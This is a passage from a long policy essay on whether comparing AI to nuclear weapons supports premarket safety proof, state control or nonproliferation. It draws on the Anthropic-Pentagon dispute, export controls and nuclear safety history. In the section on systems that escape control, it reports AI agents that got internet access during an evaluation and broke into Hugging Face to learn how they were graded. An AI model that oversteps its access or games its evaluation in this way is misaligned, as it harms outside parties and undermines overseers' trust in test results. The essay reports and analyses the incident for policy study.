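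That is a prediction, and predicting that states will do something doesn't give them the right to do it. Robert Wiblin, a podcaster who has spent years calling for more government oversight of AI, thinks the essay moves from predicting state action to justifying it (Wiblin, 2026). Some of the text supports his reading. Thompson writes that he would prefer the American government to hold this power, and that Anthropic "needs to align itself with that reality". On TBPN, Thompson made a milder request, that Anthropic sell to the government while Congress passed a law on digital surveillance.

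Thompson's essay has a mixed record as a prediction so far. The government tried to seriously damage Anthropic, and it won in the D.C. Circuit. But six months after Thompson set out his two options, neither had happened. Lin had struck down the broadest measures and noted that officials were discussing collaboration with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. These events cannot refute Thompson, because he was writing about systems that could one day rival an army.

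Wiblin also doubts that fear of private superweapons explains what the government did. A government with that fear would presumably have acted against the whole industry, asked Congress for new powers and worried about designs leaking to China. Instead it punished one company and accepted contract termination terms from OpenAI that it had supposedly found intolerable a month earlier. Lin likewise concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", although the D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential. If Wiblin is right, the episode is poor evidence that governments act on the nuclear argument, though he partly agrees with the argument itself.

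### Whether the government would be a better steward

The main moral argument for state control is democratic. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Even a term as plain as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to judge who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. Anthropic's contract would have given a company some part in that judgement. Thompson adds that Amodei is neither elected nor accountable to the public.

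Wiblin accepts that this is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier. But he thinks a democracy must also protect people from being forced, under threat of ruin, to work on projects they oppose. He cites a poll by YouGov and the *Economist* in which nearly twice as many Americans supported companies restricting military use of their AI as said the military should use it however it wants. One poll lacks the authority of an act of Congress, though Congress had not voted on these restrictions.

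Dwarkesh Patel answers Aschenbrenner and Thompson more directly. He agrees that it is crazy to entrust superintelligence to private companies, but sees no reason to think the government would do better. In his view, "nobody is qualified to steward the development of superintelligence". To show what a government could do with the technology, he estimates the cost of monitoring the whole country by camera. The United States has about 100 million surveillance cameras. Processing one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens (small units of data) per frame and ten cents per million tokens, would cost about $30 billion a year. Patel expects the price to fall tenfold each year, which would reduce the annual cost to $300 million after two years.

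He also values the ability of subordinates to refuse. In 1989 East German border guards did not shoot people crossing the Berlin Wall. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at a nuclear early warning station, judged that a report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not pass it on. People would lose that protection if their government's soldiers and officials were obedient AI systems. Putting a model under state command therefore replaces some dangers with others. In the asymmetric stakes argument, p, the chance of catastrophe, would have to include the chance that a government uses AI to end political freedom.

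Patel would change his mind if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and it might use its lead to take over the world. He agrees that such an organisation should not be a private company. But he expects many competitors, so the government can usually find a willing supplier and has little excuse for seizing any one of them. Smith would reply that many private armies are hardly better than one. Their disagreement depends partly on unknowns such as how many organisations will be able to build the strongest systems and whether any of those systems could defeat a state.

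Patel's distrust of government extends to safety regulation. Terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are vague enough for an administration to use against models it dislikes. It might call a model manipulative for criticising its tariffs, or call a model's refusal to help with surveillance a danger. A requirement for premarket proof is particularly easy to abuse in this way, because an official can block a release without proving anything. Legislators could reduce the risk by listing the dangers precisely and letting developers appeal to a court. The Anthropic litigation is only partly reassuring about such appeals, since one court examined the government's reasons sceptically and the other deferred to its judgement on national security.

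Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Smith quotes at length, defends property and the rule of law. Ball concedes that the military probably should not agree to terms like Anthropic's, but he thinks the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain why. By threatening the company's survival, he argues, the department told every investor that the government will take what it wants in the name of national security and that private property no longer means anything.

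This objection concerns how the government acted, and it leaves room for state control by lawful means. Congress took over fissionable material in 1946 by statute, whereas in 2026 a cabinet secretary used procurement powers meant for other purposes. Gruber remarked at the time that Congress was absent from the affair. If AI becomes as dangerous as the bomb, the nuclear precedent would support a public law covering every developer rather than a penalty for one company that refused a contract.

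Critics also accused supporters of AI regulation of hypocrisy. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had favoured government control of AI was now against it. Wiblin replies that people care how a government uses its power as well as whether it has any. Someone who lets a fire chief close streets for public safety can still object if he closes them to collect bribes. This reply is logically sound, since a person can consistently want safety rules for all frontier developers and oppose forcing one of them to assist with surveillance. But advocates of regulation still have to address Patel's practical worry, because the officials who used procurement law against Anthropic might also run the licensing system.

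### Secret from the moment of discovery

State control of nuclear weapons has always included control of knowledge. Ordinary information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it, but under the Atomic Energy Act, some information is secret as soon as anyone creates it. Lawyers call this information "born secret", and the Act calls it Restricted Data. It includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of nuclear material for them, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified. The government has argued that the rule also covers ideas that a private person works out from public sources.

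The government tested that claim in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge issued a temporary ban. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the doctrine violates freedom of the press.

The doctrine already applies to AI in one narrow case. If a model combined published physics into a workable bomb design, the design would meet the definition of Restricted Data even though nobody had given the model a secret. The Act does not cover pathogens, computer attacks or methods of training AI, so Congress would have to pass a new law to treat them the same way. Andreessen said in 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him they could classify the mathematics behind AI, as the government had once classified parts of physics.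 A rule that broad would also make safety harder to prove, since outside researchers could not examine classified methods.

Discoveries in cryptography have made the issue more immediate. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, but they said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause, though the companies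 had restricted access to the findings.

The discoveries support part of the case for state control. Executives of two private companies decided what the public would learn about a weakness in systems that almost everyone uses. According to the newspaper, the NSA could only make requests of them. Under a born-secret rule for cryptography, the government would have had legal control of the findings from the first day. A premarket proof requirement would not have applied, because neither company had put the models on the market.

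But the NSA both protects American networks and breaks foreign codes, so it may have reasons to leave some weaknesses unrepaired. Secrecy also may not last long, because two companies made such discoveries separately and others may do so soon. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but not slow down, because nobody can assume that the findings will remain within one country or a few laboratories.

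### Keeping powerful AI from rivals

A person can reject government ownership of AI and still want the government to decide which foreigners may have it. Amodei's remark about North Korea reflects this position. He wants to deny advanced chips to China, and he uses the comparison to nuclear weapons to convey how much harm he thinks a rival could do with the chips.

Thompson thinks Amodei cannot stop at export restrictions, because a company that makes something like a nuclear weapon should expect the state to control it too. However, governments regularly restrict exports of weapons that private companies make. An American manufacturer can build fighter jets for profit and still need permission to sell one abroad. The comparison with North Korea supports restricting who can buy the technology. To justify state ownership, Thompson must also argue that an American company would itself be a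 danger to the state.

The fullest nonproliferation strategy is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It proposes that governments track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards against misuse. The main aim is to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from acquiring AI that could help them build weapons of mass destruction.

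*Superintelligence Strategy* expects deterrence to restrain the great powers. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead through superintelligence, its rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strike its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It therefore warns against an American Manhattan Project for AI, since China would see such a project as a bid for dominance. The nuclear comparison leads the paper to oppose the kind of government programme that the 2024 report to Congress recommended.

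Thompson warns that the chip controls could make China more likely to attack Taiwan. China depends on advanced chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which gives it a strong reason not to attack. If the United States cuts China off while continuing to rely on the same factories, China loses less by destroying them. And if AI is worth as much as nuclear weapons, China may prefer that nobody have it. On this reasoning, the stronger the comparison with nuclear weapons, the riskier it is to deny chips to a rival that can retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want more chip factories in the United States, which would reduce what China could gain from such an attack, but the factories would take years to build.

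The American government briefly applied nonproliferation to commercial AI models in June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic argued that it had to switch the models off for everyone. On 30 June, the company announced that the department had lifted the controls (Willison, 2026).

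An order aimed at foreigners thus took the product away from Americans as well. A uranium exporter can refuse one customer and still serve the rest, but a company with a very large number of online users may not know which of them are citizens. The government began by restricting who could use the models, and it lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards against a cybersecurity risk that researchers at Amazon had found. For those weeks, Anthropic was in much the same position as it would have been under premarket proof, except that its models were already on sale when the government intervened.

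Smith worries about individuals more than foreign states. He imagines an angry teenager who removes the safeguards from an AI agent and has it design a lethal virus and order a sample from a laboratory. He asks why society lets the public use such agents without licences or monitoring when it bans tanks. Part of his answer is that agents, like cars, are too useful to withhold. If so, preventing proliferation to individuals would require controlling dangerous abilities within a product that anyone can buy. The developer would need to show that its safeguards hold against a determined user, which a safety review could examine.

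The historian Niall Ferguson argues for arms control with China, which would restrain the leading powers as well as everyone else. A Cold War precedent is the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers. Each kept enough weapons to destroy the other, and neither had to prove its missiles safe. A similar AI agreement could slow a race that makes both sides careless. But it would be hard to combine with chip controls, because China has little reason to accept a freeze that preserves an American lead. The 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy met a similar objection.

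### Who would have to show that the state's AI is safe

State control removes the need for permission to sell a model, but the model could still behave in ways nobody intended. If Russell is right that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, one owned by a government's military is no safer than one owned by a company. People living under that government would have as much reason as any customer to want evidence that the system is safe.

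The contract dispute shows how the duty to judge a model's reliability can move from the developer to the department. Amodei did not believe that Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and he offered to help the department improve autonomous weapons systems. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, his judgement would no longer stop the department from using Claude in this way, and someone inside the department would have to decide whether the model was reliable enough. The clause provides no test of safety, because a model can be unfit for a legal use.

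An official in that position would have conflicting duties, because the department that wanted the weapon would also judge the evidence about it, perhaps during a war and probably in secret. The Atomic Energy Commission had a milder form of this conflict when it both promoted and licensed nuclear power. A government could reduce the conflict by giving the decision to an independent office with access to classified work and the power to refuse approval. The developer would still have to supply much of the evidence, because it knows how it trained the model and has seen how the model fails.

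Nonproliferation does not address an even larger part of the safety problem. A government that kept frontier AI from every foreign state and terrorist group would still have to decide whether its own citizens could safely use it. Even the best security around a model's weights does not prevent accidents when the rightful owner runs the model.

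## The case that the comparison supports neither

Some critics of the nuclear weapons analogy see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Enriching uranium takes a lot of electricity, but governments that want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons restrict uranium and centrifuges, not electricity. Restricting electricity as if it were a weapon would do great harm for little gain in safety. These critics think rules made for a weapon are wrong for AI, whether the rules demand proof of safety, put a model under state command or deny it to other countries. Most of them still want to regulate particular uses of AI, and many would also spend more on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

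### Whether a model can be safe in itself

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that whether an ability is harmful depends on context, which a model often lacks. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password might use a model to read public profiles, choose a target and write a persuasive email. Each task is harmless by itself, and the model cannot determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud. A developer who had to prove before release that the model could never help this criminal would have to stop it from writing persuasive emails for anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead strengthen defences against such emails, such as spam filters, browser protections and staff training.

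They also describe a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when the company validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. A regulator who tested the tool on hospital wards could have caught this, whereas a general finding that the underlying software was safe would have been of little use to doctors.

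But people do not always wait for a hospital to adopt a tool. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects very rapid AI progress, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A regulator who examines medical devices may never see this use. Some abilities, such as providing a reliable method for making a pandemic virus, also need very little context to be dangerous. A regulator could ask a developer to show that a model lacks a few such abilities without asking for proof that it is harmless in every use.

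### Why Horowitz and Kahn reject nonproliferation

The case against denying AI to other countries starts from how nuclear nonproliferation worked. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel whose members let some countries have nuclear materials for energy and withhold them from countries that want a bomb. A cartel works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn think AI has no such input. They consider advanced chips the nearest equivalent, but a poor one.

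Horowitz and Kahn also point out that a single crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This affects what a policy of denial can achieve, because a country one year short of a bomb has none, while a country one year behind in AI still has last year's models, which may be good enough for most business and military purposes. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Their point about gradual value is therefore a weaker answer to Aschenbrenner and Ben Thompson, who mainly worry about systems that could overpower a state.

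Their remaining objection is that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. They take seriously the fear that AI will give unskilled people the knowledge to make weapons of mass destruction, though they consider it uncertain. They add that more physics PhDs also make it easier for a country to acquire such weapons, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. This comparison somewhat understates the risk, because a doctorate takes years and the graduate can refuse to help a terrorist, while a model can give the same help to thousands of people at once.

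Horowitz and Kahn would rather upgrade the institutions that already govern most areas where people might use AI. Financial regulators would handle a bank's lending model, for example, and weapons testers would handle an army's targeting system. Their examples of good governance include the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

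Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, call AI the opposite of nuclear weapons because companies design it for mass use. They then suggest an FDA-like system of staged launches, audits and risk assessments. The FDA, however, requires proof before sale, since a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until it has shown the agency that the drug is safe and effective. One can therefore accept their whole case against nuclear-style controls and still want developers to prove some AI products safe before release.

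### The comparison with industrialisation

Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument against state control. He writes that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI is closer to industrialisation, which changed the whole economy and had thousands of applications. He argues that if the reasoning of Aschenbrenner and Ben Thompson had governed the industrial revolution, the state could have requisitioned any factory, dictated terms to any manufacturer and destroyed any business that refused. Industrialisation did produce chemical weapons and aerial bombing, but free societies responded by banning or regulating them, without taking command of industry as a whole. Patel would likewise ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and add laws against government abuses such as mass surveillance.

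Free societies have sometimes directed factories in an emergency, but that falls well short of taking over an industry permanently. Patel himself mentions the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War.

A more serious difficulty is that industrialisation also produced nuclear weapons, and governments restricted the means of making them rather than only punishing their use. Congress took over fissionable material in 1946. Hatz recounts that the early plans for international control went further and would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only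 under IAEA safeguards. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise forbids states to make or stockpile chemical weapons, not only to use them.

Patel could answer that these controls fell on a few branches of industry and left the rest alone. That is true, and it is why his comparison counts against a general takeover of AI. But a government can apply the same solution to AI only if it can identify the dangerous branch. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the journalist Derek Thompson that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at the same time. Thompson remarks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". If the factory has no separate parts, a government cannot shut down only the part that makes weapons.

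### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Derek Thompson suggested that, if AI is abnormal, it may compel governments to adopt "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which lists three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts an activity because of expected harm that no one has yet demonstrated. It burdens people who are not directly responsible, as when a company loses the right to sell a tool because a criminal might misuse it. And it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. An intervention need not have all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

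By this test, a law requiring premarket proof of safety would have the first mark and usually the second, but not the third if Congress passed it in the ordinary way. The export order that shut down Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 is harder to defend because a government department imposed it without a new law. Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly relaxed about milder measures. They call chip export controls a modest intervention and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

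The second mark fits misuse much better than accidents. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the criminal is directly responsible. If an AI system attacks the hospital without being asked to, the company that built or ran the system may be the only party to hold responsible. A rule that burdens the company is then no longer unfair in the way Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable, since a bomb needs enriched uranium or a similar material. With AI, a leak of a model's weights or a cheaper way of training could suddenly undo the policy, and a society that had relied on it for protection would be badly prepared. They also expect governments to keep adding restrictions as the first ones fail. A government might begin by restricting chips,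 then ban open-weight models, then license ordinary online access, and finally restrict what researchers may publish or where they may work. They ask advocates to say in advance where they would stop.

Encryption is a precedent for government overreach. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring backdoors that would give it access, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. Governments can therefore misjudge a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and harmful uses, but this precedent doesn't show that they would be wrong about one that helped people make pathogens.

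### Resilience against hackers and pathogens

In cybersecurity, resilience mostly means finding and repairing weaknesses before attackers use them. Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, caused billions of dollars in damage on the early internet. Software companies responded by improving their testing, issuing repairs faster and paying outsiders who reported flaws, and governments did not restrict computers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long been able to find flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems.

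This adjustment was painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and they want governments to help them test and repair their systems. In 2025 they wrote that better tools for finding flaws tended to favour defenders over attackers. By September 2026, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they thought it plausible that AI agents would upset this balance and said that urgent action was warranted.

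To prevent biological attacks, people who make this case would focus on the steps between information and a weapon. An attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and needs practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Governments can require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, keep track of who has access to dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures help whether or not the attacker has used AI.

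In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei worried that a sufficiently capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Amodei has a commercial interest, since his company's closed models compete with free ones. However, he asks only that capable open-weight models go through the same mandatory tests before release as closed models, not that open-weight models be banned.

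Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience also requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies to work together, which the federal government does poorly. A president can restrict a few AI companies by himself. They use this contrast to explain why restriction is tempting, but it also weakens their proposal. If hospitals are unlikely to receive the help they need, policymakers have to compare restrictions with the defences that hospitals will actually have.

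### Koonin's alternative to approval before release

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, tries to work within such limits. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former Under Secretary for Science in the Department of Energy, supports domestic rules on how people use AI. He is much more doubtful about controlling frontier AI development worldwide, because he thinks governments could not detect violations and the public would not give up the benefits for long. He also expects mandatory safety tests before release to be ineffective, because the risks are broad, people use models in many ways and change is fast.

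Instead of approval, he would require frontier companies in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests, attempts to make the models misbehave, and incidents. A government body with confidential access to these records would supervise the companies continuously, as examiners supervise banks, and could require them to reduce a risk before it became a public crisis. This goes well beyond President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

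Under Koonin's scheme, the company whose experiments cannot settle whether its model would help an amateur make a pathogen would record the result and show it to the examiner. It could release the model unless the examiner intervened. Under premarket proof, it could not release the model until it had better evidence. An active examiner might reach the same decision as a licensing agency, but an overworked one would let the model through.

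Koonin admits that banks are easier to supervise than AI companies. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company that disliked its examiners could move abroad or publish its weights. He accepts this limit because he expects supervision to make domestic companies more accountable, not to control AI everywhere. He would also keep American and allied companies at the frontier, protect critical infrastructure and fund research into how models work internally, which could make later oversight easier.

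Koonin wants narrow international agreements modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. His candidates are weapons that kill without real human control, the use of AI to design biological or chemical weapons, and AI-enabled attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. In each case the harm is severe and the legitimate uses are few. He takes the screening of DNA orders as a template, since inspectors can check whether a company screens its orders. But he warns that AI may help people design dangerous sequences that existing databases do not recognise, so the screening will need constant updating.

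### Models that nobody can recall

A rule about use takes effect after a model is available. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can watch for illegal use and cut off a customer. A person who has downloaded the weights can use them in private and remove the safeguards, and police may learn of it only after an attack. The threat of prison will deter some of these people, but probably not someone who expects to die in the attack or never be caught. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the developer's last chance to prevent misuse is before release.

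Supporters of open models dispute how much this matters. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and warns that rules penalising them would give leadership in open models to other countries. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position, supporting openness where people can manage the risks but warning that it can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it.

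An American law also could not stop a foreign company from publishing its weights. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of leading American models in July 2026. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and would have to include even the Chinese government. He thinks China might agree because it too has reason to fear biological weapons. Without such an agreement, requiring proof of safety before release would delay dangerous American models while similar foreign ones spread, and resilience would be the main protection against the foreign models.

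### Systems that escape control

Resilience is a less complete answer to an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained internet access during an evaluation. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Patel's ban on launching cyberattacks would be awkward to apply here, because nobody had decided to launch one. A rule requiring proof of safety before public release would not have applied, because OpenAI was still testing the agents.

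Kapoor and Narayanan now admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They say known security methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They propose making companies liable for what their agents do, setting standards for how companies organise safety work, and investing in better ways to control agents. The AI Futures Project rejects the assumption that control is enough if the systems remain misaligned. It expects AI to improve itself until it can overcome the barriers Kapoor and Narayanan rely on.

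Stronger defences would still help against a rogue system, which has to break into the same computers as a human hacker. But resilience assumes that society can recover from the initial harm, and it might not if people permanently lost control of a superintelligent system, as Christiano fears. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such a catastrophe speculative. In November 2026, they and a colleague still argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience "must become central" among a broad set of defences.

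*AI as Normal Technology* accepts that its approach could make things worse if its view of superintelligence is wrong. It lists open model releases among the measures that would strengthen society against ordinary AI but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. It advises governments to pursue such measures cautiously and to be ready to change course. A government could stop encouraging open releases at any time, but people would keep the models they had already downloaded.

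## What nuclear authorities have required to be proved

Nuclear history offers three possible precedents for premarket proof. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. Since 1968, American warhead designers have worked to numerical limits on the probability of accidental detonation. A company that wants to run a reactor must persuade a regulator that the reactor is safe enough. Only reactor licensing lets an outside authority reject a private applicant for lack of evidence, but the weapons programme also produced methods of proof that AI developers could use.

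### The calculation before Trinity

In the summer of 1942, physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller suggested that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. This fusion would release more heat, which could spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, consulted Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that they needed further experiments to rule out a runaway reaction.

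When the Trinity test took place in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the project relied on theory. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, had worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found it "just incredibly unlikely", he said in a 1991 interview published in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. Wiescher and Langanke write that without measurements, physicists could not call atmospheric ignition impossible.

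Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the test. At each temperature they compared R, the rate at which hot air loses energy as radiation, with G, the rate at which fusion would supply it. They called the ratio the safety factor:

S = R / G.

If S is above 1, the air loses energy faster than it gains it, and the fire dies out. They had no measurements from which to calculate G, so they deliberately overestimated it. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that every reaction would release as much energy as the most energetic one they thought likely. Even with these assumptions, S never fell below about 1.6.

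That is a thin margin, since a 60% error in the wrong direction would remove it. But S fell that low only at roughly 100 billion degrees, whereas a bomb heats the air to a few million. In a comment that Horgan reprints, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that no weapon then under consideration could have come near the dangerous temperature. The report nevertheless recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. It also warned that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

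Later work confirmed the conclusion. In 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller asked another group to redo the calculation from first principles, and it reached essentially the same result. Physicists at Oak Ridge later used a new accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion and found it less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. The project had tested the atomic bomb a year before it wrote up the full argument and some years before anyone measured the crucial quantity. Premarket proof would have required both the measurement and the written argument before the test.

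Everyone who judged the question also worked for the project. At the test, Bethe worried only that the initiator, a part he had helped design, would fail. Compton may have been less confident. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that he had approved the test after putting the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Bethe rejected any such figure, saying there was no chance at all and that Compton had not seen the calculations. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, odds of one in three million would have meant an expected loss of nearly 800 lives. That risk would also have been roughly 30 to 300 times the annual limit that Russell proposes for extinction.

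The calculation is still a precedent for part of the asymmetric stakes argument. The physicists recognised that one possible outcome was so bad and so final that they needed a reason to rule it out in advance. But they examined only one side effect, and no authority was prepared to refuse permission if their answer was unclear.

### What went wrong at Castle Bravo

Nine years later, Los Alamos badly underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb design, which it tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The designers expected the test, called Castle Bravo, to produce an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.

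The bomb used a new fuel, lithium deuteride. Only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and nearly all the rest was lithium-7. Designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as almost inert. But fast neutrons from the explosion split the lithium-7 as well, which produced more tritium and made the explosion much larger. The 1946 report had guarded against error by exaggerating a known reaction. The same caution would not have helped at Bikini, because the designers had left out the lithium-7 reaction.

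The error was less dangerous than it might have been. *Castle Bravo* (2013), a government history produced by Los Alamos and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, cites a message in which the designers gave an upper limit for the yield two weeks before the test. They did not expect the explosion to be that large but said safety planners should allow for it, and the actual yield did not exceed the limit. The planners used the maximum yield to protect people and the most probable yield to protect equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, kept aircraft far enough away for an explosion of more than 15 megatons, which may have prevented immediate deaths. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives an estimated maximum of only 8 megatons. The government history has better evidence because it relies on the message itself, though Los Alamos has an obvious interest in defending its designers.

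Radioactive fallout nevertheless reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, American servicemen on Rongerik, and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. According to the government history, the atolls were contaminated because forecasters had not adequately considered how much debris would fall from the stratosphere, not because of the unexpected yield. An explosion of the predicted size would also have sent a huge cloud to that height. When a radiation detector on Rongerik went off its scale that afternoon, commanders doubted the reading because a search aircraft, which had not passed near the atoll, had reported nothing unusual.

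The planners therefore left a margin for error in the size of the explosion but none for error in their model of fallout. An AI developer could make the same mistake by leaving a wide margin on its tests for biological weapons while overlooking some other danger.

A calculated risk also leaves out the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose a developer's argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has missed something important, and that the risk would then be 1 in 100. The total risk is

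(1/1,000 × 1/100) + about 1/1,000,000,000 ≈ 1/100,000.

That is ten thousand times the developer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. A regulator would learn little from a more precise version of the one-in-a-billion estimate and would do better to pay independent experts to look for what the argument omits.

### Limits on accidental detonation

A modern warhead contains conventional explosive wrapped around a core of plutonium. The explosive must squeeze the core evenly from all sides to cause a nuclear explosion. A bullet or a crash is more likely to set off the explosive at one point. American designers therefore follow a rule called one-point safety. If the explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear release equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million.

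Under the rule, designers must show that even if an accident sets off the conventional explosive, a nuclear explosion will almost certainly not follow. They do not have to estimate how often bombers crash or soldiers fire at warheads.

In 1966 and 1968, American bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland. Conventional explosives scattered radioactive material over both sites, but neither accident caused a nuclear explosion. Two months after the Thule crash, Carl Walske, the senior Pentagon official for atomic weapons, set limits that designers still call the Walske criteria. In normal storage and handling, the chance that a weapon detonates by accident must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. The chance must not exceed one in a million per abnormal event, such as a fire or crash. The United States then had about 30,000 warheads. If each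 had just met the first limit, the expected number of accidental detonations in normal conditions over the stockpile's lifetime would have been 0.00003.

Nobody can test a billion warheads, so designers rely on a warhead's design to show that it is safe. Strong barriers keep stray electricity away from the detonators. Switches in those barriers let current through only after receiving a signal that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Other essential parts stop working in a fire before the switches can fail, which leaves the weapon inoperable. If two switches each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an accident, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

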